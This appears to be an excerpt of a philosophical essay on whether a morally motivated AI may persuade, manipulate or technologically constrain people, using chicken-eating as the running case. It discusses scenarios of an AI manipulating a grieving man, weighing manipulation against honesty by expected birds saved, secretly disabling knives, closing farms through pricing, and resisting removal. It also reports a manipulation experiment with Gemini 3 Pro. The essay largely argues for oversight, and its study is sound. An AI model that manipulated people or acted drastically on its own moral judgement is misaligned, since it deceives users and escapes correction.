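Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move abroad. Before she has had a weekend to think, her father sends her accurate statistics about how often emigrants regret leaving. The statistics may all be relevant, but she may still resent getting them, because he evidently didn't trust her to look into the question herself. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts the other person's judgement, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make.

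Critics disagree about Tsai's claim that rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion. If so, the fault lies in how the persuader offered the reasons. *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, likewise maintains that merely giving arguments, without manipulation, is not paternalistic. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that Tsai's conclusion is broadly right but explains it differently, arguing that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will.

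This last explanation seems the most useful for a moral AI. Such an AI would nearly always have good reason to trust its own judgement over other people's, so if distrusting their judgement were enough to make persuasion wrong, it could hardly argue with anyone. But it could easily avoid arguing with people who had asked it not to. Tsai's complaint is also weaker when a decision harms someone else. Moving abroad is mostly the woman's own business, whereas a chicken has a great deal at stake in what a shopper buys.

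Not giving reasons can be disrespectful as well. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that trying to change people's minds with reasons is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If an AI made cultivated chicken very cheap without ever telling anyone that it thought killing chickens was wrong, it would be ending the practice while treating shoppers as if they could not understand why.

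Some beliefs are hard to challenge respectfully by any method. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, discusses beliefs that people keep largely for personal reasons, such as loyalty to their family, but regard as proof of their own good judgement. Suppose a cattle farmer's son believes that there is nothing wrong with killing animals, partly because he could not bear to think badly of his father. A persuader who ignores this loyalty is insensitive, and one who tells the son that it explains his belief insults his intelligence. The persuader could instead address the loyalty indirectly, by mentioning that good people have often taken part in bad practices, but Marshall thinks this treats the son's feelings as a means of controlling him.

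Marshall accepts that persuasion may still be justified, but thinks it can leave the persuader with some duty to make amends. His charge of manipulation seems too harsh if the remark about good people is true and the persuader would readily admit why she made it. The charge is much fairer if she would have made the remark whether or not it was true.

### A persuader far better than its listener

In the experiment with champion debaters, the AI made about 37 factual claims in one conversation. If checking each claim took five minutes, checking them all would take more than three hours. Hardly anyone would do this, so most listeners would have to trust the AI or rely on a general impression that it must be right.

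A stronger reasoner would make the problem worse. A beginner who plays through a chess champion's analysis may follow every move and still not know whether the champion has left out a better reply. Similarly, someone who talks to a moral AI might understand each step of its argument but be unable to tell whether a slightly different argument would lead to a different conclusion.

An AI doesn't manipulate people simply by being very persuasive, because a good argument, such as a short proof in geometry, can also be very hard to resist. This is a problem for one possible rule, that legitimate influence must be easy to resist. *Rational Persuasion, Effort and ‘Easy Resistibility’* uses examples of rational persuasion to challenge the usual version of this rule, which depends on how much effort resisting takes. A better test would look at why people find the AI persuasive.

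### Five marks of legitimate persuasion

One mark of legitimate persuasion is that it would still work if the listener knew its aim and method. Breakey calls a similar idea the "sunlight test". Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. A surgeon who relied on this could hardly say so beforehand without weakening the effect. The test is good at exposing hidden tricks like this one, but it doesn't detect open pressure such as a teenager's nagging, because everyone can already see what the teenager is doing. Some harmless persuasion may also fail the test, since a stubborn man may reject good advice once he learns that someone wants him to take it.

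Another possible mark of legitimate persuasion is that the persuader would have found it harder to lead the listener to the opposite view. Suppose an AI can convince 60% of listeners of a true conclusion and 55% of them of its opposite. For a listener who thinks the AI is equally likely to argue for the truth or for a falsehood, finding the argument convincing raises the chance that its conclusion is true only from 50% to 60/(60 + 55), or 52%. If the AI could convince only 10% of listeners of the falsehood, the chance would rise to 60/(60 + 10), or 86%.

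Current chatbots would probably do badly on this test, since they can make people's moral judgements either stricter or more lenient. But failing the test does not prove manipulation. A history teacher could teach her class the wrong date for a battle as easily as the right one, yet she manipulates nobody by teaching the right one. Her pupils are relying on her honesty. When a persuader fails the test, listeners need some other protection more.

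The most obvious protection is to let the listener check the argument or have someone else check it. An AI could help by making three claims instead of 37, which would take 15 minutes to check at five minutes each. It could also give the source of each claim and send them all in writing, so that the listener can show them to a friend. A second AI could check many more claims, but only if the first AI had no control over it. Moral premises are harder to check than facts. Anyone can look up how long a chicken lives on a farm, but not how much its death matters. The best check on a moral premise is probably to discuss it with people who reject it.

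Those people can also supply the strongest counter-arguments, which a fair persuader should include. An AI that wrote the opposing case itself could follow this rule and still cheat, by choosing objections that sounded strong but were easy to answer. It would be fairer to let a livestock farmer, or a philosopher who defends eating meat, write the opposing case and reply to the AI's answer. This would also help with the previous problem, because a falsehood is harder to defend when an able critic can answer. The rule must have limits, though, since a geography teacher doesn't manipulate her pupils by leaving out the arguments for a flat earth.

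Finally, the listener should have agreed to the conversation and be free to leave it. Someone who asks for a recipe has not agreed to hear a moral argument, though a single sentence offering one would do them no harm. Agreeing to a conversation also doesn't mean agreeing to hidden methods. A man can leave a street preacher by walking away, but if the same AI runs his phone, his bank and his doctor's surgery, it can raise the subject again wherever he goes, so it would have to accept one refusal as applying in all of those places.

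None of these marks is enough by itself, and persuasion can be innocent without all five. A stranger who shouts that a mushroom is poisonous has no time for counter-arguments and hasn't asked permission to speak. The marks matter most when the persuader is powerful, the subject is disputed and there is plenty of time.

### Three conversations with a meat-eater

Suppose an AI would like a man called Daniel, who eats chicken most days, to stop.

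In the first version, Daniel asks what is supposed to be wrong with eating chicken. The AI tells him that it thinks killing chickens for food is wrong and that it hopes to change his mind. It gives him three reasons, with sources, and then the best reply by a philosopher who disagrees. The philosopher argues that a chicken with a pleasant life and a quick death has lost little and would not otherwise have existed. The AI offers to stop whenever he likes.

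In the second version, Daniel asks for ideas for dinner. The AI has studied his past messages and knows which facts will affect him and in what order to present them. It suggests a lentil curry and, while they discuss spices, mentions several true things about chicken farms. It leaves out the field mice and the philosopher's reply, and never tells him that it wants him to give up meat.

In the third version, Daniel's dog died last week. The AI knows he makes rash decisions when he is tired, so it waits until one in the morning. Then, without asking, it sends him real footage of a dying hen, describes the hen in the words he used about his dog, and asks him to promise never to eat chicken again.

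| Mark | Open argument | Dinner ideas | Late-night message |
|---|---|---|---|
| It survives disclosure | Yes | Probably not | No |
| The opposite view would have been harder to instil | Uncertain, but the critic's reply helps | Probably not | Probably not |
| Daniel can check it | Yes | Only what the AI chose to mention | Not before he answers |
| It includes the best counter-argument | Yes | No | No |
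| Daniel agreed and can leave | Yes | He agreed to talk about dinner | He can ignore it, but never agreed |

The open argument is clearly acceptable and the late-night message is clearly not, though some accounts of manipulation have trouble explaining what is wrong with the message. On Noggle's original account, the AI has perhaps done nothing wrong, because Daniel's horror at the footage may be exactly what the facts call for. Klenk's account explains the wrong better, because the AI chose the hour for the weakness of Daniel's judgement and not to help him see the reasons. If it had asked him a month later, at midday, whether he wanted to watch the same film, the emotion could have been a legitimate part of the argument. Many anti-smoking campaigners use distressing pictures in this way, and the pictures need not be manipulative if the danger is real.

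The conversation about dinner is harder to judge, because the AI says nothing false and Daniel may well be glad of the curry. Blumenthal-Barby's question about Daniel's attitude seems the right one. If he found out what the AI was trying to do, he might not mind, or he might wonder what else it had been steering him towards. The AI could avoid the problem by saying at the start that it would like him to eat less chicken and asking whether he wants to know why. Some people would say no, and an AI that followed the five marks would have to accept not persuading them.

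### Whether manipulative tactics work

The AI might lose little by being honest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind researchers tested one of the company's own models, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion, from 0 to 100, about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

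The model had a hidden goal in both versions. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not mention such tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A second AI searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not.

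On public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effect, although one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. On investments, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing their views or getting them to invest their own bonus. On supplements, it reversed more people's views than the other version or the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not consistently predict how well it persuades. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

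People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had disparaged other people or made the listener doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it, in which case those tactics did not cause its failure to persuade them.

The experiment did not include a fully honest persuader. Even when the researchers had not asked it to manipulate, the model hid its goal and argued for one side, which Breakey would probably count as manipulation in many of the conversations. The results suggest that an AI could stop appealing to fear and guilt and still persuade nearly as well. They don't show how much less persuasive it would be if it also revealed its aim and included the best counter-arguments.

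### Rules for AI companies

Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice define manipulation mainly by its harmful results. Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's own, broader definition treats any deliberate attempt to get round a person's reasoning as harmful in itself, whether or not it succeeds or leaves the person worse off. The company published results on manipulation with Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also mentioned manipulation or related ideas in documents about their models.

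The difference would matter a great deal for a moral AI. If the late-night message led Daniel to eat lentils instead of chicken, it would probably not harm him significantly, so a rule based on results might permit it. An AI that aimed only at good results could defend almost any trick the same way. A rule about methods would restrain the AI even when it was right about the results.

### Manipulation as the lesser wrong

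Suppose the visitor could save this spring's child with a lie, by telling the farmers that the gods had appeared in a dream and asked for a goat instead. Most people would forgive the visitor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. More think there is usually a moral reason against it, which a strong enough opposing reason can outweigh. On that view, the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work, much as someone who uses force should use the least restrictive means. Breakey also allows that rational manipulation might be justified in rare, urgent cases where a great deal is at stake.

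The argument seems to extend to chickens. Suppose honest conversations lead 100 of every 1,000 people to give up chicken, and manipulative ones lead 150. If each would otherwise have eaten 25 birds a year, manipulating 1,000 people spares 1,250 more birds a year than talking to them honestly, or just over one for each person manipulated. Anyone who thinks killing a bird is seriously wrong will find it hard to explain why a manipulative conversation is worse.

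The strongest reply is that people may find out. Suppose that after a scandal only 20 of the 1,000 still avoid chicken, because the others are angry and no longer believe what the AI told them. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the expected number who avoid chicken is 150(1 − *q*) + 20*q*, or 150 − 130*q*. This is lower than the 100 from honest conversations whenever *q* is above 5/13, about 38%. An AI that held slanted conversations with billions of people could hardly expect to keep them secret unless it also controlled what people could learn about it, which would be a much greater wrong. Exposure might also make people stop believing the AI about other things, such as medicine or the safety of a bridge.

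This reply is weaker against a single lie in an emergency. If the farmers learn next year that the visitor invented the dream, the child will still be alive, although they may not believe the visitor next time. The case for manipulation is therefore strongest when the harm is great and immediate and honest methods have failed. Those conditions rarely hold for an AI that can talk to people for years and can also offer substitutes and payments.

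People can also remove much of the objection to manipulation by consenting to it in advance. Marshall suggests that underhand rhetorical tricks may be permissible if someone has consented to them with a full understanding of what could happen. A man who knows that he becomes violent when he drinks might ask an AI to distract him, flatter him or make him feel guilty whenever he reaches for a bottle. He would be using the AI's skill to carry out his own decision. He would have to give his consent while sober, and he would need a way to withdraw it.

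When nobody has consented and honest methods have failed, manipulation is probably better than force for the visitor with one night to save a child, because a lie causes no physical injury. Over a longer period, open force has the advantage that people can contest it. Farmers under a curfew know who is restricting them and can protest, appeal or point out a mistake, whereas deceived farmers can do none of these things until they discover the deception. A society that wanted to keep some control over a moral AI might reasonably prefer a mild, public law to years of skilful manipulation that nobody noticed.

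## Control without threats

The visitor could also end the sacrifices without a curfew, a lie or a warning, by replacing every knife in the village with one that goes blunt when it touches human skin. The farmers could still cut bread with these knives but could not use them to kill a child. This is technological management, which means designing devices and places so that nobody can do a forbidden act. An AI that used it widely might take away a great deal of freedom without threatening anyone. Even if the AI blocked nothing, people might still be unfree if all their choices depended on its permission.

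### Immobilisers and alcohol interlocks

An electronic immobiliser makes a car harder to steal without threatening the thief, because the engine won't start unless the device recognises the key. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard first estimated, in *The engine immobilizer*, that the device halved the probability of theft. The published version, *The engine immobiliser*, gives a fall of 40%, which allows for thieves who switched to cars without the device. Each device cost about €50, and it took 34 of them to prevent one theft, at a total cost of about €1,700. In the United States, car theft fell by 80% between 1990 and 2020. Farrell found, in *The Great American Car Crime Decline*, that theft of cars with immobilisers fell by 80% relative to a matched group.

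An alcohol interlock lets a car start only if the driver blows into a tube and the breath contains little or no alcohol.

Blocking a crime may move it to another place, method or offence, as when a thief stopped by an immobiliser burgles a house instead. Criminologists call this displacement, and it seems to be unusual. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that changed a setting to prevent crime, and found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27% they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the project. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

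There are exceptions. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from a British centre for security research, describes a study in which robbery, vehicle theft and bicycle theft rose after anti-burglary devices were introduced. After Rotterdam's port tightened its security, port employees began helping cocaine smugglers get past the checks. Researchers can also miss crimes that move to a distant town or take an unexpected form. The overall pattern makes sense if many crimes are impulsive and only some offenders, such as drug traffickers, have enough at stake to look for another way.

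*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that people who lose only the freedom to act on their immoral motives may keep those motives. Religious duty might be as strong a motive as a craving for cocaine. A father who believes the gods want him to sacrifice his daughter would still believe it after his knife went blunt, and he might drown her instead.

### "Shouldn't" and "can't"

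The most careful legal discussion of such devices is *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013). These devices prevent people from committing a crime, whereas ordinary law tells them not to. Rich calls a government measure an "impossibility structure" if it makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, not only for people whom a court has found dangerous. An interlock in a convicted drunk driver's car is ordinary crime control, but one in every new car would be an impossibility structure. When Rich wrote, the American government and carmakers were developing a sensor for that purpose.

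Rich sees large benefits. The victim comes to no harm, the would-be offender doesn't go to prison, and the police have no crime to investigate and so no reason to stop innocent people. A device also works the same way on everyone, whereas police officers and judges may treat people differently. And people may come to see an act that nobody ever commits as unacceptable, so that over time the device has fewer attempts to block.

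The main practical problem is that devices make mistakes. Suppose drivers make a million trips, 10,000 of them drunk, and an interlock stops 99% of the drunk trips and 1% of the sober ones. It then stops 9,900 drunk trips and 9,900 sober ones, so half of the people it strands have done nothing wrong. An interlock also can't make exceptions. A woman who has had three glasses of wine may have a good reason to drive if her son is bleeding and no ambulance can reach them. A court could take that into account afterwards, but the interlock would still keep her from driving. Such devices have also been unpopular in the United States, where regulators in the 1970s briefly required new cars that would not start until the driver wore a seat belt. The public outcry led Congress to forbid the requirement.

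In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich accepts perfect prevention for strict-liability crimes, which don't depend on what the offender intended, but thinks that for most offences it threatens people's freedom of thought. A speed limiter only has to measure the car's speed. Whether a man who walks off with a suitcase is stealing it depends on whether he thinks it is his, so a machine that stopped all thefts and nothing else would have to read his mind. The visitor's knives avoid this problem only because they are crude, so a surgeon could not use them.

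### The freedom to fall

In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition a violent teenager called Alex so that he can no longer hurt anyone. The prison chaplain objects that Alex, though no longer a wrongdoer, is no longer capable of moral choice. The legal scholar Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, broadly agrees with the chaplain. He argues that it is better for people to do right for the right reason than because they have been conditioned to, though he doesn't claim that a freely chosen murder is better than conditioned good behaviour.

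Brownsword argues that citizens ordinarily have two chances to shape their society's moral character: they help to decide the rules, and then they decide whether to obey them. In a society that controlled every risk by design, they would have neither. He considers a compromise that would make only the gravest harms impossible and leave people free to commit minor ones. This would save lives, but it would remove the choice where the reasons for choosing well are strongest. Another compromise would protect potential victims instead of disarming attackers. If everyone wore a light vest that made blows harmless, people could still decide to attack each other. Brownsword suspects that this would fail too, because an attack that can't hurt anybody is hardly a wrong, and people would learn little by resisting the temptation. He reaches no firm conclusion.

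The objection to the vests seems too demanding. It implies that other people must stay vulnerable so that Alex can become good, and they never agreed to be part of his moral education. Also, most people learn decency from small choices about honesty and kindness, without ever seriously considering murder.

Alex loses what Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, calls the "freedom to fall". Harris thinks virtue is impossible without this freedom, and that the reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and better thinking in general. According to *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, he is inconsistent about why this freedom matters.

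Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the God Machine, a thought experiment that Harris considers horrific. The machine is a computer that monitors every human mind. When someone is about to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes that person's mind without their noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs, so people could still cheat on their taxes and learn from it. To show that most people would remain free, Persson and Savulescu describe someone who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. They think this person stays freely, because the lock played no part in the decision. The comparison seems right for someone who would never have killed anybody, but it doesn't show that the person whose mind the machine changes is free.

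In that person's case, they argue more bluntly that autonomy does not include a right to commit atrocities, and that the freedom to do so is worth almost nothing beside the harm to the victims. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who similarly warns against exaggerating the value of freedom. It also quotes another writer who doubts whether giving up freedom to prevent harm is worthwhile on a large scale.

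The reply succeeds against the would-be murderer, who can't complain of losing the ability to harm others because nobody has a claim to it. But the machine also reads the minds of billions of people who would never hurt anyone, and they can object to the loss of privacy. Persson and Savulescu answer that people don't accuse an all-knowing God of violating their privacy. A believer could, however, accept that God knows their thoughts and still not want a computer to know them.

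### Whether blocking an act is coercion

On the threat-based account that descends from Nozick, none of these devices coerces anyone. With an immobiliser, the thief gives up because the engine won't start, not because he fears a threatened consequence.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses a broader concept, interference. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The farmer loses an option when the knife goes blunt, just as when a guard holds the farmer's arm. An account that includes removing options is clearly better for judging a capable AI, because otherwise an AI could lock everybody in their homes and truthfully say that it had coerced nobody. The Nuffield Council's ladder supports this view, since it places eliminating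 choice above every penalty.

Not every lock is coercive, though. A woman who locks her own car doesn't deprive a thief of anything he was entitled to use. An interlock that a government installs against her will does stop her from using her own car, and the God Machine interferes with a person's own mind. It seems reasonable to say that a device coerces people when it overrides their control of their own bodies or belongings, and protects when it guards someone else's. By this standard, an AI could give every child a vest that no blade could pierce without coercing anyone, but it would coerce the farmers if it secretly disabled their knives.

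Disabling the knives would still be justified if nothing gentler could save the child in time. But the AI would then have used force, however quietly, so the case would not be a success for non-coercive methods. Even Europe's immobilisers depended on some coercion, because the law compelled carmakers to fit them, though an AI could have avoided that by paying the €50 itself.

### The kindly master

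People can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, named after the Roman republic. The tradition's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may always let the slave do whatever he likes, but the slave still acts only by permission. This is domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for talking politics but chooses not to. His test for enough freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

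Such power can control people even when its holder does nothing. *Digital Domination* (2025) notes that a slave will probably adjust his conduct to suit his master, because he expects the master to step in otherwise. If people knew that a moral AI disapproved of meat and could close every farm overnight, some would give up meat to stay on good terms with it. The AI might then mistake their caution for agreement.

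The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold imagine machines that are ethically better than people and limit human options so skilfully that nobody notices. They ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". They also concede that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was when societies banned slavery and child labour in factories. But people could read those laws, argue about them and vote to change them, which they couldn't do with restrictions they didn't notice.

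The residents would still not be free if they stopped wanting to leave. IEET's *Freedom*, an essay on Pettit's work, describes a prisoner who learns to want only what the warden allows. If freedom meant not being frustrated, he could free himself by changing his wishes, which is absurd. An AI that changed everyone's tastes until they liked its rules would not make them free either.

Victims of wrongdoing are already at someone's mercy, so depending on a reliably good AI could be an improvement for them. A wife whom the AI protects from a violent husband has escaped one master, and she would surely prefer her new position even if she now depends on the AI. Pettit can agree, because he wants to secure the liberties that everyone can enjoy at the same time, and killing and beating people are not among them. He would object that the power that restrains her husband also extends to what she says,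 where she works and how she votes. Her only assurance that the AI won't interfere with these is its continued good will.

Pettit's rival Niko Kolodny objects instead to subordination, which means having another person as one's superior. According to Pettit, Kolodny's objection applies only to relations between individual humans. On that view, an AI might not subordinate anyone, although a person who controlled it could subordinate everyone. Pettit's idea seems more useful here because it covers any agent with the power to interfere.

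### Whether adding options is enough

The gentle routes may seem nothing like a zoo. Cultivated chicken gives shoppers another choice, and they can refuse a genuine offer, so neither seems to take any option away.

However, new options can drive out old ones. Suppose 1,000 people in a town buy chicken, and the last chicken farm needs 200 customers to survive. If 850 of them switch to cheaper cultivated chicken, the farm closes, and the other 150 can no longer buy farmed chicken. It would be odd to say that anyone has coerced them, because they had no right to their neighbours' business, and ordinary competition often closes businesses this way. But an ordinary company can't do this in every market at once. An AI that could, and that set its prices in order to close the last farm, would be deciding what the 150 could eat. It could reduce the problem by leaving a few farms in business until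 their customers lost interest, but those farms would keep killing chickens until then.

Even if no option ever disappeared, the reply would show only that the AI had not interfered. A master who gives a slave better food and a library adds to the slave's options and is still his master. Upside Foods dominates nobody by selling cultivated chicken, because it can do very little to a customer who refuses. The AI's offers are different because it could do much more to someone who refused. A farmer might accept its money because he wondered what would happen if he didn't, and once he relied on the money, refusing would be even harder. The gentle routes may not be the source of the AI's power over people, but using them doesn't remove it.

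### Authorisation, refusal and reversal

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, describe a personal AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that the refusal does not coerce the assistant's owner if the owner can easily buy meat in person or through another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody if other supermarkets are nearby. If everyone had to shop through that assistant, its refusal would be coercive. They therefore recommend keeping several AI systems with different values available.

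This remedy has a flaw when the systems are moral AIs. If they all judged correctly, they would agree that killing animals for meat was wrong, and might all refuse to buy it. Several independent systems would still be worth having, because each could expose the others' mistakes and help stop any one of them from seizing control. But the shopper would also need a way to buy food without any AI's approval.

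Steingrüber and Baum think that moral uncertainty creates the need for public authorisation. If people were certain that a rule was correct, that would be reason enough to impose it, but since they aren't, those who live under the rule should perhaps have a say in it. A moral AI might conclude that it needs nobody's consent because it knows it is right, but the public has only the AI's word for that. Las Casas would add that even real knowledge gives no right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the view that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

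Authorisation is worth little if people can't withdraw it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligent authority whose narrow mandate lapses unless people renew it, and which human institutions can suspend or dissolve. He concludes that even if such an authority were benevolent, it would dominate people, because they could not effectively contest its decisions. Politicians can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its governor and appoint a new one. The overseers of a far more capable AI might not be able to tell whether it had done well, and the AI could influence the figures they used to judge it, in which case checks that work separately for a bank would fail together.

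This is a strong argument against relying on expert supervision, but it has less force against a plain right to refuse. A town doesn't have to understand an AI to vote it out, any more than a patient needs a medical degree to change doctors. It is harder to make sure that the AI would leave. In 458 BC the Roman dictator Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned, but the people around him expected him to resign and could have punished him for staying. If an AI could resist removal, Rost thinks people would have to rely on its values or on built-in limits that it couldn't get around, and nobody has shown how to build such limits for a system that capable.

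Some changes are also easier to undo than others. A town could go back to ordinary cars by removing the interlocks, but it couldn't easily bring back a breed of chicken after the last flock had died. An AI that respected people's right to reverse its work would keep a few flocks alive. It could also try a measure in one willing region before offering it to others, and build devices that switch off after five years unless voters renew them.

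The ability to reverse a change matters most if the AI is wrong about morality. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the God Machine, but they would keep some acts, such as torturing innocent people, on its list permanently. If members were about to vote to remove one, the machine would interfere with the decision. Nobody could then overrule it, even if its builders had made a mistake. If Americans had built such a machine in 1850, when federal law required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, it might have made escape impossible. Rich lists the loss of beneficial lawbreaking among the drawbacks of perfect prevention, and Brownsword quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's remark that such a system, if well made, leaves no room for civil disobedience.

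A moral AI would by assumption not have made that mistake. But a badly wrong AI could be just as confident and argue just as well, so people who wanted protection from it would need to apply the same safeguards to both AIs.

### Developers' rules on drastic action

Two AI companies have published rules that address this problem. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them to express disagreement by raising concerns, proposing alternatives or declining to take part in something they think is wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It also tells them not to deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing them. Anthropic accepts that a model might be right that some drastic act would do good, and might even know it. It still wants the model to hold back, because people don't have the model's evidence and need to be able to trust it anyway.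 It admits that some good will be lost if the act would have been right.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec reach a similar result by telling models not to pursue goals beyond their instructions, such as enforcing laws or morality on their own initiative.

Both sets of rules are meant for systems whose judgement nobody can yet verify, so they don't settle what an AI with proven good judgement should do. But they would restrain a moral AI that others could not tell apart from any other AI. In the farmers' village, it could refuse to help with the sacrifice and explain why under Anthropic's rules, but it could not secretly replace the knives. Under OpenAI's rules, it could not even dig the irrigation channels until somebody asked.
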